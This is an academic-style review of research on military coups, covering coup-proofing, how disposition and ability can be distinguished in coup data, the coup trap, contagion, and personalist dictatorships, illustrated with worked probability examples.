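Counterbalancing works by making some soldiers willing to fight others, so it also makes a coup more dangerous for everyone else. De Bruin finds that coup attempts seldom lead to civil war but are more likely to do so when the state has an armed counterweight. She compares two coups in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that grew into a civil war. In the game, a counterweight makes the colonels more likely to split, which is the outcome both are trying to avoid.

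A divided army should also be worse at fighting other enemies. Units whose commanders rarely meet will struggle to plan an operation together, and a ruler who fears his best officers may not want them to gain experience leading large forces. Powell argues in his dissertation that coup-proofing weakens the state's ability to mobilise against insurgents, and that a leader who is particularly afraid of a coup may tolerate an insurgency instead of strengthening the army to defeat it.

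His results partly support this. Authoritarian leaders were more likely to face an insurgency when heavy structural coup-proofing coincided with a high risk of a coup. Leaders with more coup-proofing also started fewer disputes with other states. They may have known their armies would fight badly, but they may also have had less need of a foreign dispute to keep their officers busy.

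## Can disposition and ability be told apart in the data?

For each country-year, the data record whether anyone attempted a coup and, if so, whether it succeeded. Researchers have to infer disposition and ability from those two facts. Plotters act only when their chance of success exceeds the minimum they will accept, so anything that improves their odds will also produce more attempts. Researchers therefore can't simply treat whatever predicts attempts as disposition and whatever predicts success as ability.

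### Two countries with the same attempt rate

Two hypothetical countries each have a coup attempt in about 2 percent of years. Country A has 200 aggrieved officers who could lead a coup, but an attempt would succeed only 25 percent of the time. Only the most desperate would accept those odds, so each officer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of trying in a given year, and the country's yearly chance of an attempt is about 200 × 0.0001 = 0.02. Country B has just 10 such officers, but an attempt would succeed 75 percent of the time. Each officer has a 1 in 500 chance of trying in a given year, so the country's yearly chance is also about 10 × 0.002 = 0.02.

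Given enough attempts, success rates can distinguish the two countries, but a list of attempts alone can't. At 2 percent a year, a country has one attempt every 50 years on average. If a researcher thinks a country is equally likely to be like A or like B, one successful coup raises the probability that it is like B to 75 percent. Five attempts would give stronger evidence, but they would take about 250 years. Researchers therefore pool many countries, which means deciding in advance which ones are alike.

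Success rates are less informative when the odds change from year to year and plotters can wait. Suppose a coup in Country A is usually hopeless, but in one year out of 20 the ruler's guard goes unpaid and the chance of success rises to 0.6. In Country B the chance is 0.6 every second year. Officers in both countries act only when the odds are better than even. Some group is angry enough to act in 40 percent of years in A and 4 percent in B. The attempt rate is then 0.02 in both countries (0.40 × 0.05 in A and 0.04 × 0.50 in B), and 60 percent of attempts succeed in both.

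Researchers could not distinguish these two countries even with centuries of data on attempts and outcomes, because the success rate reflects only the years in which plotters chose to act. The difference still matters a great deal to the countries' rulers, because if both disbanded their guards and the chance of success stayed at 0.6, Country A would have an attempt in 40 percent of years and Country B in 4 percent.

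The success rate does not reveal the plotters' threshold, the worst odds they would accept, either. In this example the threshold is 0.5, but 60 percent of attempts succeed. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* (Qi 2024), the working paper that estimated ρ at 0.71, assumes that the gain from success and the loss from failure are roughly equal, which gives a threshold of 50 percent. Qi sees some support for this in the 49.9 percent success rate of 491 attempts. But that rate averages the odds of all the attempts plotters chose to make, and this average can be higher than their threshold.

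Success rates still give some evidence of the odds plotters faced. In Qi's figures, Haiti and Venezuela have each had 13 coup attempts since 1950, of which nine succeeded in Haiti and none in Venezuela. If each Venezuelan attempt had the 29 percent chance of success that Albrecht and colleagues found for combat officers, the probability of 13 failures would be about 1 percent. Venezuelan plotters therefore probably faced, or accepted, unusually bad odds. This depends partly on coding, because Finer counted 1958 as a military intervention in Venezuela, while Qi's figures include no successful coup there that year. If one failure were recoded as a success, the record would be much less surprising, because the probability of one success or none is about 7 percent.

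### France and Syria

Belkin and Schofer found a similar problem when they compared France, whose last successful coup was in 1958, with Syria, whose last was in 1970. When they wrote in 2003, neither country had had one for more than thirty years, yet they thought specialists would agree that Syria was at much higher risk. Strong civilian institutions protected French governments. Syria's rulers had prevented coups with patronage, rival forces and an officer corps drawn from loyal ethnic groups.

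Belkin and Schofer call this an observational equivalence, which means that two different explanations lead to the same observations. They sort regimes by their underlying risk and by how well their leaders guard against coups:

| | Little or ineffective coup-proofing | Extensive and effective coup-proofing |
|---|---|---|
| **Low coup risk** | Coups are very rare. Example: industrialised Western states | No regimes should be here, because leaders have no need for coup-proofing |
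| **High coup risk** | Coups are extremely frequent. Example: Syria in the 1950s and 1960s | Coups are somewhat uncommon. Example: Syria under Assad |

Western states such as France look much the same as Assad's Syria in a list of coups, but Syria, unlike France, would again be at risk of a coup if its ruler's precautions lapsed. This is why Belkin and Schofer object to "opportunity" as a category.

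Belkin and Schofer's data show no coup attempt in France between 1960 and 2000, but French generals tried to oust de Gaulle in 1961, so France is a less clear example than it appears. Still, by the end of the century, few people would have disputed that France was less likely to have a coup than Syria.

The table also doesn't separate disposition from ability. Patronage gives officers a reason to stay loyal, while rival forces make a coup harder to carry out, and both put Syria in the same cell. A researcher who knew that coup-proofing had kept Assad in power still wouldn't know whether his officers were content or afraid that a coup would fail.

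Belkin and Schofer used the equivalence to criticise an earlier measure of coup risk, which counted a country's coups in the previous ten years. By that measure, Syria in the 1990s was as safe as France. In data on 124 countries from 1966 to 1986, countries with more recent coups had less counterbalancing (coefficient −0.241, standard error 0.100), while countries at higher risk by Belkin and Schofer's own structural measure had more. They concluded that the count was probably wrong, because leaders at risk should be the ones who divide their armies.

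*Coup risk, coup-proofing strategy and leader survival* challenges that assumption, arguing that leaders do less to weaken their armies as coup risk rises because a strong army can threaten a coup in response. A leader might then wait until the danger has passed before setting up a presidential guard, which would put some regimes in the cell that Belkin and Schofer expected to be empty. Coup risk can't be observed directly, so the disagreement depends partly on how each study estimates it.

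If armies can deter their rulers in this way, ability also shapes disposition. A general who could easily take power may receive the budget and promotions he wants, and so have no reason to attempt a coup. The data would then show a strong army and no coups, and a researcher using a statistical model might conclude that an army's strength doesn't affect the risk of a coup.

### Predictors that measure both sides

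Disposition is particularly hard to measure. Belkin and Schofer reviewed 21 proposed causes of coups and judged that neither officers' personal grievances nor the military's grievances as an organisation could be measured across many countries. They added that all militaries have grievances. Powell had the same problem, because grievances rarely reach the press unless a coup follows. In Mauritania in 2008, for example, a coup followed the dismissal of the heads of every branch of the armed forces.

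Researchers use substitutes instead, but most of them could affect both disposition and ability:

- **Military spending.** In *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, Powell expected extra resources to make soldiers less willing to intervene but more capable of doing so. If spending has no effect on attempts, that could mean it doesn't matter or that the two effects cancel out.
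- **Income.** A richer state is a bigger prize, which raises B. It can also pay officers well, which gives them more to lose, and it can afford better guards. Belkin and Schofer cite research in which growing wealth goes with more coups among poor countries and fewer among moderately wealthy ones.
- **Past coups.** *LSE's Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup*, an account of a forecasting project, describes a recent coup as both creating opportunity and signalling disposition. It shows officers that a coup can work, and it may also mean that some of them still want power.

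Adding more control variables won't separate disposition from ability. A researcher can hold income constant while studying military spending, but spending will still reflect both soldiers' contentment and their strength.

### The missing variable

A selection model needs a variable that affects whether coups are attempted but has no direct effect on whether they succeed. The assumption of no direct effect is called an exclusion restriction.

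Suppose a lottery doubled officers' pay in some countries, and pay had no effect on what happened once a coup began. If attempts in those countries became rarer and a larger share of them succeeded, the higher pay must have discouraged the weaker plots. A researcher could use the size of the change to estimate ρ, the correlation between the unmeasured causes of attempts and of success.

Real variables rarely meet this condition. Harsher punishment for failed plotters raises C, but it also lowers p, because it frightens the officers whom the plotters need to join them. In Singh's account, a coup succeeds when other officers expect it to, and those officers have pay, grievances and fears much like the plotters' own. The plotters' chance of success therefore depends partly on the disposition of the rest of the army, and almost anything that changes what plotters want also changes their odds.

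Qi uses the number of previous coups as the excluded variable because it "may not directly impact the outcome of a specific coup attempt". But officers who have lived through several coups may be quicker to work out who is winning. Powell's results for a different but closely related measure, the time since the last attempt, also give a reason for doubt. When he leaves out spending per soldier, attempts are less likely to succeed the longer a country has gone without one (coefficient −0.028, standard error 0.010). With spending included, the estimate is −0.018 and no longer significant.

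Powell left the time since the last attempt out of two of his seven success equations, the ones for ground-combat organisations and the counterbalancing score. Rulers who have gone a long time without a coup have had longer to build rival forces, so part of the apparent effect of those forces could come from whatever else makes coups fail in such countries. But the equation for the paramilitary share includes the variable and still links rival forces to failure, so the omission probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

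### Plots nobody records

Coup data usually start with the attempt, after officers have formed a plot, kept it secret and decided to go ahead. Suppose 20 groups of officers plot against each of two rulers. One ruler's informers catch 18 groups. Under the other ruler, 18 groups give up because they can't find enough allies. Each ruler faces two attempts, so the two armies appear equally loyal, although 20 groups in each wanted to take power.

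The Cline register records only about one plot for every three coup attempts. If most plots end without becoming public, the true number is far higher. Governments may also have invented some of the recorded plots.

Good informers can also distort the success rate. If the secret police catch careless plotters more easily than careful ones, attempts will be rarer but better organised, and a larger share will succeed. A pay rise that made officers content could produce the same result by discouraging all but the plotters with the best odds. Powell leaves plots out partly because he thinks the reasons a plot is uncovered may differ from the reasons a coup fails. That is sensible, but it means his attempt equation measures officers' disposition only after the secret police have stopped some of the plots.

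### Reading attempts and outcomes together

Neither the number of attempts nor the success rate is enough alone, but together they can sometimes show whether disposition or ability has changed. For example, four groups of officers might have chances of success of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and all have a threshold of 0.6. Only the last group attempts a coup, so the expected success rate is 70 percent.

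If everyone becomes angrier and the threshold for acting falls to 0.4, two groups act, and their average chance of success is 60 percent. If the threshold stays at 0.6 but everyone's chances improve by 0.2, two groups act, and their average chance is 80 percent. Attempts double in both cases, but the success rate falls when officers become angrier and rises when their odds improve. Economists similarly look at price and quantity together to tell a change in demand from a change in supply.

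Disposition and ability are easiest to tell apart in civil wars. In *The Causes and Outcomes of Coup during Civil War*, Bell and Sudduth (2017) found that coup attempts are more likely during a civil war but significantly less likely to succeed. In *Leader culpability and coups during civil war*, Sudduth (2020) reports that war raises the likelihood of an attempt by about 82 percent. If war only made coups harder, attempts should have fallen. This suggests that war makes officers more willing to accept bad odds. Consistent with this, Bell and Sudduth also found that the risk of an attempt is much higher when the rebels are strong enough to threaten the government's survival, since an officer who expects his side to lose the war has less to lose by attempting a coup.

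Another possible explanation is that war changes who leads coups. If more attempts came from field commanders and fewer from generals in the capital, attempts could rise and the success rate could fall without anyone becoming angrier. The gap Albrecht and colleagues found between elite and combat officers is large enough to make this plausible. Comparing wartime and peacetime coups by their leaders' positions would test it.

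Powell found that higher spending per soldier goes with fewer coup attempts and a lower chance of success, though he treats spending as a way to reduce soldiers' willingness to attempt a coup. If spending only made soldiers more content, it should have discouraged the plotters with the worst odds and raised the success rate. It looks more as if spending worsens plotters' odds, perhaps because well-paid colleagues resist them. Spending might also make plotters more content, but the results can be explained without that.

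In other cases the method cannot tell disposition and ability apart. By Qi's figures, military regimes have about 17 coup attempts per 100 country-years and democracies about 2.3, but the success rates are similar, at 48 percent in military regimes and 52 percent in democracies. Military regimes may have more officers close enough to power to try. Or their officers may have both stronger grievances, which lower the success rate, and better odds, which raise it. The method also assumes that plotters judge their odds correctly. If officers in one country are overconfident, they will attempt more coups and fail more often, just as they would if they were angrier.

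### Same motive, different result

Another way to separate disposition from ability is to find countries where officers had the same motive and see where they acted. Powell tries this with a term-limit comparison, in which Honduras and Niger had coups but Ecuador, Nicaragua, Chad and Algeria did not.

These cases show that tampering with term limits isn't enough to cause a coup, but they are weaker evidence that ability made the difference, because Powell matched the presidents' actions, not officers' feelings about them. In Ecuador, the legislature loosened the limit for President Correa. In Niger, according to Qi, President Tandja dissolved a court that opposed him and called a referendum to stay in office. Officers there could object to much more than a longer presidency, so Niger isn't a close match for Chad or Algeria, which also abolished their limits. Powell's explanation would be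 more convincing if the armies of Honduras and Niger were also less divided or worse paid than those in the countries without coups, which his own measures could show.

Comparing one country with itself over time avoids some of these problems. Syria had frequent coups in the 1950s and 1960s but no successful ones in the three decades after 1970, although much about the country stayed the same. This makes Assad's coup-proofing a plausible cause. But he used patronage and rival forces together, so the comparison doesn't show which worked.

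### Evidence that would do better

Better evidence would come from officers who considered a coup and decided against it. A colonel who refused to join because he thought the plot would fail was held back by ability, while one who refused because he supported the president was held back by disposition. Trial records sometimes contain such refusals, since prosecutors ask whom the plotters approached. But defendants have reason to deny that they wanted power, and a court under the ruler's control may invent evidence.

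Historians could use the files of a fallen regime's security services to count the plots that informers reported, including those that never became attempts, and compare them with the coups that took place. They would have to allow for informers who exaggerated to please their superiors.

Surveys could measure disposition before any coup attempt. Few officers would openly admit to favouring a coup, but researchers can ask indirectly. They give half the officers a list of four harmless statements and the other half the same list plus a fifth, that the army should sometimes remove a government. Each officer reports only how many statements he agrees with. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.4, about 30 percent agree with the fifth statement, and no officer has revealed whether he does. The governments most worried about coups are probably the least likely to allow such a survey.

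Natural experiments, in which an outside event changes only disposition or only ability, would be the best statistical evidence. For example, a ruler might copy a foreign government's presidential guard for reasons unrelated to his own officers' mood. *Counterbalancing, Spatial Dependence, and Peer-Group Effects*, by Böhmelt, Ruggeri and Pilster, used data from 1976 to 2005 and found that leaders imitate counterbalancing among countries that share a history of coups, but not among countries that merely share a non-democratic form of government. That weakens the experiment, because the countries copying one another are already the ones where officers are most likely to want power.

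## Why are coups more common where coups have happened before?

A country that has had a coup is more likely to have another, a pattern political scientists call the coup trap. The states on Powell and Thyne's list of coup attempts averaged about five each, and a roughly equal number of states had none. A coup may cause later ones by making officers angrier or better at plotting. But some countries may have been at higher risk all along.

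### Londregan and Poole's study

Londregan and Poole (1990), in *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power*, studied 121 countries from 1950 to 1982. They allowed for the possibility that poverty causes coups and that coups cause poverty. They found that poor countries were more likely to have coups, and that a past coup raised the risk of another even after they accounted for income. They found little sign that coups slowed economic growth.

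The Globalist describes a "classic study", almost certainly this one, in which each doubling of income per head cut the probability of a successful coup by 40 to 70 percent, depending on the region. Later estimates are smaller. Belkin and Schofer reran nearly the same model on data for 1960 to 2000, and their coefficient implies that doubling income cuts the odds of a coup by about 25 percent. In *Coup Traps*, a draft paper on Africa, Collier and Hoeffler (2005) found that doubling income cut the risk of a plot by only 14 percent.

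Part of the difference may come from what each study counts. Collier and Hoeffler found that low income makes plots more likely, plots more likely to become attempts, and attempts more likely to succeed, so a study of successful coups includes the effect of poverty at all three stages. Their finding suggests that poverty affects plotters' ability as well as their disposition, perhaps because poor states are bad at stopping them.

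One objection to Londregan and Poole is that their source for political events, the *World Handbook of Political and Social Indicators*, records irregular transfers of executive power, and some of these weren't coups. They include seizures of power by rebel armies and invading foreign armies. Some of the coup trap in their data could therefore be civil wars following coups, or coups following civil wars. Belkin and Schofer compiled their own list of coups and still found the pattern, so the objection applies to the size of the estimate more than to its direction.

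Poverty could also keep the trap going if coups made countries poorer. According to *Coups Cut GDP 10–12% Within Five Years*, a summary of newer research, successful coups reduce income per head by 10 to 12 percent, and the loss has not begun to shrink after five years. This contradicts Londregan and Poole, but the lost income would explain only a small part of the trap. If doubling income cuts the risk of a coup by 40 to 70 percent, losing 10 to 12 percent of income raises it by about 8 to 25 percent. A yearly risk of 4 percent would rise to between 4.3 and 5 percent.

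### A trap without a trap

Suppose half of all countries have a 10 percent chance of a coup every year and the other half have a 1 percent chance. These chances never change, whatever happens. If a country had a coup last year, the probability that it belongs to the risky half is

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01) ≈ 0.91.

Suppose half of all countries are risky, with a 10 percent chance of a coup each year, and half are safe, with a 1 percent chance. If a country had a coup last year, the probability that it is risky is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01), or about 0.91. Its chance of a coup this year is therefore 0.91 × 10% + 0.09 × 1%, or about 9.2 percent. If it had no coup last year, the probability that it is risky is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99), or about 0.48, and its chance of a coup is about 5.3 percent. Countries that had a coup last year are thus about 1.7 times as likely to have one this year, even though no coup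 has changed any country's risk.

The same sorting can make the risk of another plot seem to fall as time passes. Collier and Hoeffler studied Africa from 1960 to 2001 and counted plots, failed attempts and successful coups all as plots. They found that the average country had a 10.4 percent chance of a plot each year, and that the risk fell by 62.7 percent with each doubling of the time since the last plot. They concluded that some countries are coup-prone because they never get through the dangerous period after a plot, not because of fixed differences between countries.

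But they pooled every country in one model, so they couldn't rule out fixed differences between countries. The table compares the yearly risks implied by their results with those from an invented continent, where the risk is always 30 percent in a quarter of countries and 3 percent in the rest. Both columns are rough calculations.

| Years since the last plot | Risk implied by Collier and Hoeffler | Risk on the invented continent |
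|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 24% |
| 9 | 10% | 7% |
| 17 | 4% | 3% |

The two columns are close, although the invented continent has no coup trap, meaning that a coup there doesn't make later coups more likely. The risk falls with time because the countries that go seventeen years without a plot are mostly low-risk ones. Africa may still have a coup trap, but the falling risk isn't enough to prove it.

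### Telling the two apart

Controlling for traits that might make a country prone to coups, such as its income or region, accounts only for differences researchers can measure. Belkin and Schofer also used random effects, which allow each country its own baseline risk. With Londregan and Poole's variables, they found that each coup in the previous ten years multiplied the odds of another by about 1.8. This is better evidence than a pooled model gives that one coup makes another more likely.

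The multiplier fell to about 1.4 when they added their own index of structural risk, and the count of past coups was no longer statistically significant in a model with more control variables. The index combines the strength of civil society, the regime's legitimacy, and whether the country had a successful coup in the past ten years, so it captures some of the effect of past coups. The results are therefore weaker evidence for fixed differences between countries than they appear.

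The usual random-effects model assumes that a country's baseline risk of a coup is unrelated to the other variables in the model, including past coups. But a country with a high baseline risk will also have had more coups, so the estimated effect of past coups can include some of the effect of baseline risk.

Fixed effects avoid this by comparing each country only with itself, but they can introduce the opposite error. If a country has exactly one coup in 30 years, the year after the coup has none, while one of the other 29 years does, so the coup seems to have made the country safer. The economist Stephen Nickell described this kind of bias in 1981, and Londregan and Poole cite his paper. The bias shrinks as each country's record gets longer.

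Coups that happen close together in one country are harder to explain by a constant risk. Togo had five attempted coups in 1991, by Collier and Hoeffler's count. This doesn't prove that one attempt caused the next, because a single political crisis could have produced all five. Risk can also change slowly for reasons unrelated to earlier coups. A country whose courts and parties are weak for twenty years may have several coups in that time and none afterwards.

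Meyersson has a similar problem in studying how coups affect economic development, since the conditions that lead to a coup may also hold back the economy. One of his solutions is to compare successful coups with failed ones, because both happen in countries at risk. The same comparison could test part of the coup trap. If later attempts were more common after successes than after otherwise similar failures, the change of government would be a plausible cause. The comparison would not detect effects that successful and failed coups share, such as officers learning how to plot.

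### How one coup could lead to another

If past coups raise the risk of another, they could do so by changing disposition or ability. Collier and Hoeffler favour disposition, arguing that an army's loyalty is normally the main barrier to a coup, and that a ruler who took power by force can't easily tell soldiers that doing so is wrong. He also lacks the acceptance that comes from a long time in office.

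Their main evidence for this is the trap itself, which other causes would also produce. They found no effect of democracy, although elected governments should face fewer plots if legitimacy protects governments. They suggest that people inside a country may judge legitimacy differently from outsiders.

Revenge and fear may also make coups recur. Belkin and Schofer cite Finer's observation that the victors of a coup soon face threats from other, rebellious units, which is why counter-coups are common. The attempt against Niger's junta in August 2026 fits this pattern. But the cross-national data don't record which officers lost their posts or friends in the previous coup, so nobody has tested how much of the coup trap revenge explains.

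Officers may also come to see intervention as normal. *The Coup Trap* (Brosio 2025), a short review of the research, attributes repeated coups in Turkey, Syria and Iraq to a belief that only the military can bring about political change. Juntas can also entrench the army's influence. After South Korea's 1961 coup, the junta put its own members on the committee that wrote the new constitution, and a party led by former officers governed until 1980.

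This explanation has some statistical support. According to LSE's account of a forecasting project, military influence in government was the strongest predictor of coup risk, more than six times as important as the next. A coup in the previous five years was also among the top four predictors. But military influence could affect ability as much as disposition, because officers who already hold power in government have less left to seize.

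Several other explanations concern ability. Officers who have taken part in a coup know which buildings to seize and whom to trust. After a successful coup, everyone in the army also knows that a coup can work, which matters a great deal if Singh is right that soldiers join the side they expect to win. And coups weaken the courts and legislatures that might resist the next one, as Belkin and Schofer point out.

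A new ruler may also be too weak to protect himself. Brosio notes that civilian leaders who take over from the military depend on its tolerance, and that an attempt to rein it in could provoke another coup. Fear of provoking one might explain why Belkin and Schofer found less counterbalancing in countries with more recent coups.

Success rates could again help distinguish disposition from ability, but the evidence conflicts. In Collier and Hoeffler's African data, attempts were more likely to succeed when more time had passed since the last event (p = 0.005), although they describe income as the only significant difference between successes and failures. The lower success rate soon after an event points to disposition, since angrier officers accept worse odds. Powell's worldwide result, that attempts are less likely to succeed after a long gap, points weakly to ability. The studies cover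 different countries, and Collier and Hoeffler count a plot as an event even if it went no further. A government that has just uncovered a plot may be more alert, so the next attempt could fail even if officers were no angrier.

### Political competition in Latin America

*The Coup Trap in Latin America* (Lehoucq 2026) covers more than 320 coups in 18 countries between 1900 and 2014, slightly less than half of which unseated the president. Lehoucq treats coups as the work of coalitions of officers and civilians. He argues that the formal and informal rules of political competition determine whether a country falls into a coup trap, in which coups recur. These rules may affect the decision to plot because politicians who can win the next election have less to gain from calling in the army.

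About half a dozen countries escaped the cycle of repeated coups, in two ways. In Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Uruguay, civilian-led coalitions survived attempts to overthrow them and then negotiated a way out through elections. In Mexico and Nicaragua, rulers purged rivals from the security forces and bought off or exiled civilian opponents, which produced long-lasting dictatorships. The first approach mainly reduced disposition, because elections gave the losers another way to gain power. The second approach also reduced ability, because the purges removed the officers who could have led a coup.

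These escapes count against the idea that a country's risk never changes. A country with a constant 10 percent annual risk would have only about a 1.5 percent chance of going 40 years without a coup. But the escapes don't show that open competition caused the change. Competition may survive only where officers have already lost interest in taking power, and Mexico and Nicaragua became stable without it. The escapes also weren't always permanent. Chile's ended when the army overthrew President Allende in 1973.

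Lehoucq also tests his theory by prediction, and his statistical models correctly predict 80 percent of the successful coups. He attributes half of the misses to early twentieth-century officers reviving the coup as a way to replace presidents, and the rest to severe struggles between the elected branches. The 80 percent figure is hard to judge without the number of false alarms, because a model that predicted a coup every year would miss none of the successful ones.

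Lehoucq also did case studies of years when the models predicted a coup and none came. He found an "atmosphere of crisis", a widespread expectation that the president would soon fall. This resembles Singh's account of how soldiers choose sides, except that the expectation forms before any troops move. Such an expectation would help explain why instability continues, because a president whom everyone expects to fall is easier to overthrow. But in Lehoucq's view, whether someone then acts and succeeds also depends on skill and luck.

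### Do coups spread between countries?

A coup might also raise the risk in neighbouring countries. Sub-Saharan Africa had five coups in the first two months of 1966, and politicians often warn of a domino effect. Richard Li and William Thompson found some evidence of regional contagion in a 1975 study covering 1946 to 1970, and the idea became influential.

Miller, Joseph and Ohl argue in *Are Coups Really Contagious?* (2018) that earlier work mistook shared risk for contagion. Regions, like countries, differ in their underlying risk of coups. In Belkin and Schofer's data, South America had about 12 coups and attempts per 100 country-years, and western Europe had about one. A coup in South America was therefore much more likely to be followed by another nearby, even if officers ignored events abroad. Events that affect many countries at once, such as a world recession, can also make unconnected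 coups happen close together in time.

Miller and colleagues controlled for region and time, then varied the other controls, how long a coup had to spread, and by what route, such as between neighbours or trading partners. Almost none of their nearly 1.2 million estimates showed a meaningful effect. Using the same method, they found that protests and other largely peaceful mass movements do spread. They also found some sign that civil wars and revolutions spread, but only to neighbours.

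They think coups don't spread between countries because officers already know how to use force and have little to learn from a foreign coup. Plotters are also few enough to talk to each other directly, so they don't need a dramatic event abroad to coordinate. That last point is debatable, since Casper and Tyson's model assumes that plotters can't safely talk to each other. A coup in a neighboring country is as visible as a large protest, but if it helped plotters coordinate as protests do in that model, the estimates should have shown some contagion.

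Between February 2021 and February 2022 there were six successful coups, in Chad, Mali, Guinea, Sudan, Burkina Faso and Myanmar, and three failed attempts. Inkstick Media's *When Putsch Comes to Shove* reports that Singh rejected contagion as the explanation for this wave. He pointed out that these countries were poor, had governments that were neither firmly democratic nor firmly authoritarian, and had recent successful coups of their own, which officers could take as precedents.

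Singh also thought that foreign governments had become inconsistent about punishing coups, partly because they feared losing security partners. This inconsistency could cause a wave of coups without contagion, since officers everywhere would expect to keep more of what they seized. But officers presumably learn how weak the penalties are by watching what happens to coup leaders in other countries. To that extent, one unpunished coup could encourage another, even in a country that is not a neighbour.

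## How does coup risk differ in personalist dictatorships?

Nearly three-quarters of coup attempts take place in dictatorships, where the most likely plotters are the ruler's own allies. Some dictators answer to a party leadership or a junta that can dismiss them, while personalist dictators choose the ministers, generals and party bosses themselves. A personalist dictator's allies have more reason to remove him, because nothing protects them from him, but they also have fewer ways to do it.

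### Regime types and the personalism score

The political scientist Barbara Geddes classified dictatorships by who controls policy and appointments. In the version she published with Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz in 2014, a group of officers holds that control in a military regime, the party in a single-party regime, the royal family in a monarchy and the leader himself in a personalist regime. A personalist leader may still be a military officer or head a party. Geddes, Wright and Frantz define a regime as the rules, written or not, about which group leaders come from and who influences policy and the choice of leader, so a regime can outlive its leader.

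Each regime keeps one label for as long as it lasts, which fits some countries badly. In Libya, for example, no single label works well both before and after 1975. Muammar Gaddafi and other young officers overthrew the king in 1969 and ruled through a council of 12. By 1974 Gaddafi had given up the premiership and his remaining administrative duties, and his power seemed to be fading. In 1975, some council members and army officers tried to overthrow him and failed. He then cut the council to five members, abolished it in 1977 and brought men from his own tribe into the security forces.

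Geddes, Wright and Frantz therefore also built a score for how personalist a dictatorship is in each year. Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin, in *The Rush To Personalize*, list the eight indicators behind it. Four concern the security forces:

- whether the leader personally controls them
- whether he has created a guard or paramilitary force loyal only to him
- whether he promotes officers for loyalty
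- whether he jails or kills officers from other groups without trial

The other four concern civilian power:

- whether he alone appoints people to high office
- whether he has founded a support party
- whether he alone picks its executive committee
- whether that committee is missing or a rubber stamp

Jin used item response theory to score coup-proofing on a scale from 0 to 1. Vladimir Putin's score, for example, rose from 0.541 to 0.606 over the 2000s.

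The personalism score is based on the leader's actions and doesn't measure what his officers think of them. It also includes some coup-proofing measures, such as a presidential guard, so a finding that personalism prevents coups could partly reflect the effect of those guards.

### Why allies let a dictator take their power

Milan Svolik's 2009 model of power-sharing explains how a dictator can escape his allies' control. No court can enforce a bargain between them, so the allies can hold him to it only by threatening a coup. The dictator gains by taking power from them bit by bit, and they can't see everything he does. When he transfers a general, for instance, they may not know whether the move is routine or part of a power grab.

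A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the threat can fail. The allies' share of power is worth 10 to them. If the dictator is making a grab and they let it pass, their share falls to 6. A coup would succeed with probability 0.7 and secure the full 10, while a failed coup would leave them with nothing. The coup is therefore worth 7. If s is the probability that he is making a grab, waiting is worth

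6s + 10(1 − s) = 10 − 4s.

The coup is better than waiting only when 7 > 10 − 4s, or s > 0.75. Allies will therefore wait if they are 70 percent sure that the dictator is betraying them. If they are 80 percent sure, they will attempt a coup, and one time in five the dictator will have kept his word.

Suppose the allies wait, the power grab succeeds, and the dictator now has his own guard and his friends commanding the troops in the capital. The chance that a coup would succeed falls to 0.3, so a coup is worth only 3. Even if the allies know that the next grab will cut their share from 6 to 3.6, they do better to accept it. Svolik calls such a ruler an established autocrat, and calls a ruler whom a coup can still threaten a contested autocrat. An established autocrat may face few coup attempts even if most of his allies would like to be rid of him.

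Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, though. Timoneda and colleagues point out that many of the steps towards personal rule, such as setting up a paramilitary force, are easy to see. In Algeria, Houari Boumédiène took power in 1965 with the help of Colonel Tahar Zbiri, whose faction came to dominate the ruling council. In 1967 Boumédiène stopped convening the council, and on 10 December he dismissed or reassigned five of its members. Four days later Zbiri launched a coup, but loyal gendarmes and air force units drove back his tanks. Zbiri knew what Boumédiène was doing, but he overestimated his own support in the army.

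Sudduth argued in a 2017 article on purges that dictators openly weaken their rivals when a coup is temporarily unlikely to succeed, which isn't necessarily when they most fear one. A ruler who has just taken power in a coup is well placed to do this because his allies have replaced the old elite and the coup has shown their strength and loyalty. Sudduth therefore expects such rulers to purge mostly in their first few years. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda's *Personalism in Dictatorships* similarly links personalism to times when the dictator has an advantage over his allies.

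Algeria only partly fits this pattern. Boumédiène had come to power in a coup two years earlier, but he moved against Zbiri's faction because he was losing control of the council. If Sudduth is right about most dictators, they mostly carry out purges when it is safe, so purges, like pay cuts, will look less dangerous in the data than they are.

### How personal control changes disposition and ability

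Song (2022), in *Dictators, personalized security forces, and coups*, gives two reasons why a dictator who personalises his security forces should face a lower risk of a coup. Personalisation weakens commanders' disposition to attempt one by tying their fate to his. A general who is the dictator's cousin, like a member of a presidential guard, will probably lose his post under anyone else. Personalisation also reduces commanders' ability, because it gives the dictator better information about them than they have about him, and they can't organise a coup if he hears about it first.

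But promoting some officers for loyalty means passing over others. In Sierra Leone, President Siaka Stevens began purging officers of the Temne ethnic group in 1970. The force commander, Brigadier John Bangura, was Temne, and in March 1971 he took over leadership of a coup that nearly succeeded but failed after another senior officer denounced it on the radio. Stevens then brought in 200 to 300 troops from neighbouring Guinea and paid his own soldiers to give up their weapons. According to *The dictator's legionnaires* (Mehrl and Escribà-Folch, 2023), personalist rulers often favour foreign recruits, who make the forces less able to attempt a coup.

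Personal rule also takes away officers' guarantees against punishment. An officer who loses an argument in a junta may keep his command and win the next one, but an officer who displeases a personalist ruler may lose his career or his life. Once he expects to be punished anyway, his threshold, the chance of success he needs before he will attempt a coup, falls. Whether he acts also depends on how his actual chance of success has changed. If his threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.5 but losing his troops cuts his chance of success from 0.7 to 0.3, he still won't attempt a coup, even though he is more willing to than before.

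### Replacing the leader or ending the regime

Plotters also differ in how much they want to change. Kim and Sudduth, in *Political institutions and coups in dictatorships*, distinguish reshuffling coups, which replace the leader but leave the same group in charge, from regime-change coups, which remove the whole group. Argentina's junta carried out a reshuffling coup when it replaced its own leader in 1970, and the officers who ended Libya's monarchy in 1969 carried out a regime-change coup.

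Kim and Sudduth use data from Chin and colleagues, who built Colpus, on 310 coup attempts against dictatorships from 1946 to 2010. Of these, 117 were reshuffling attempts and 193 aimed at regime change. For failed attempts, the coders had to judge what the plotters would have done if they had won, so some labels are guesses.

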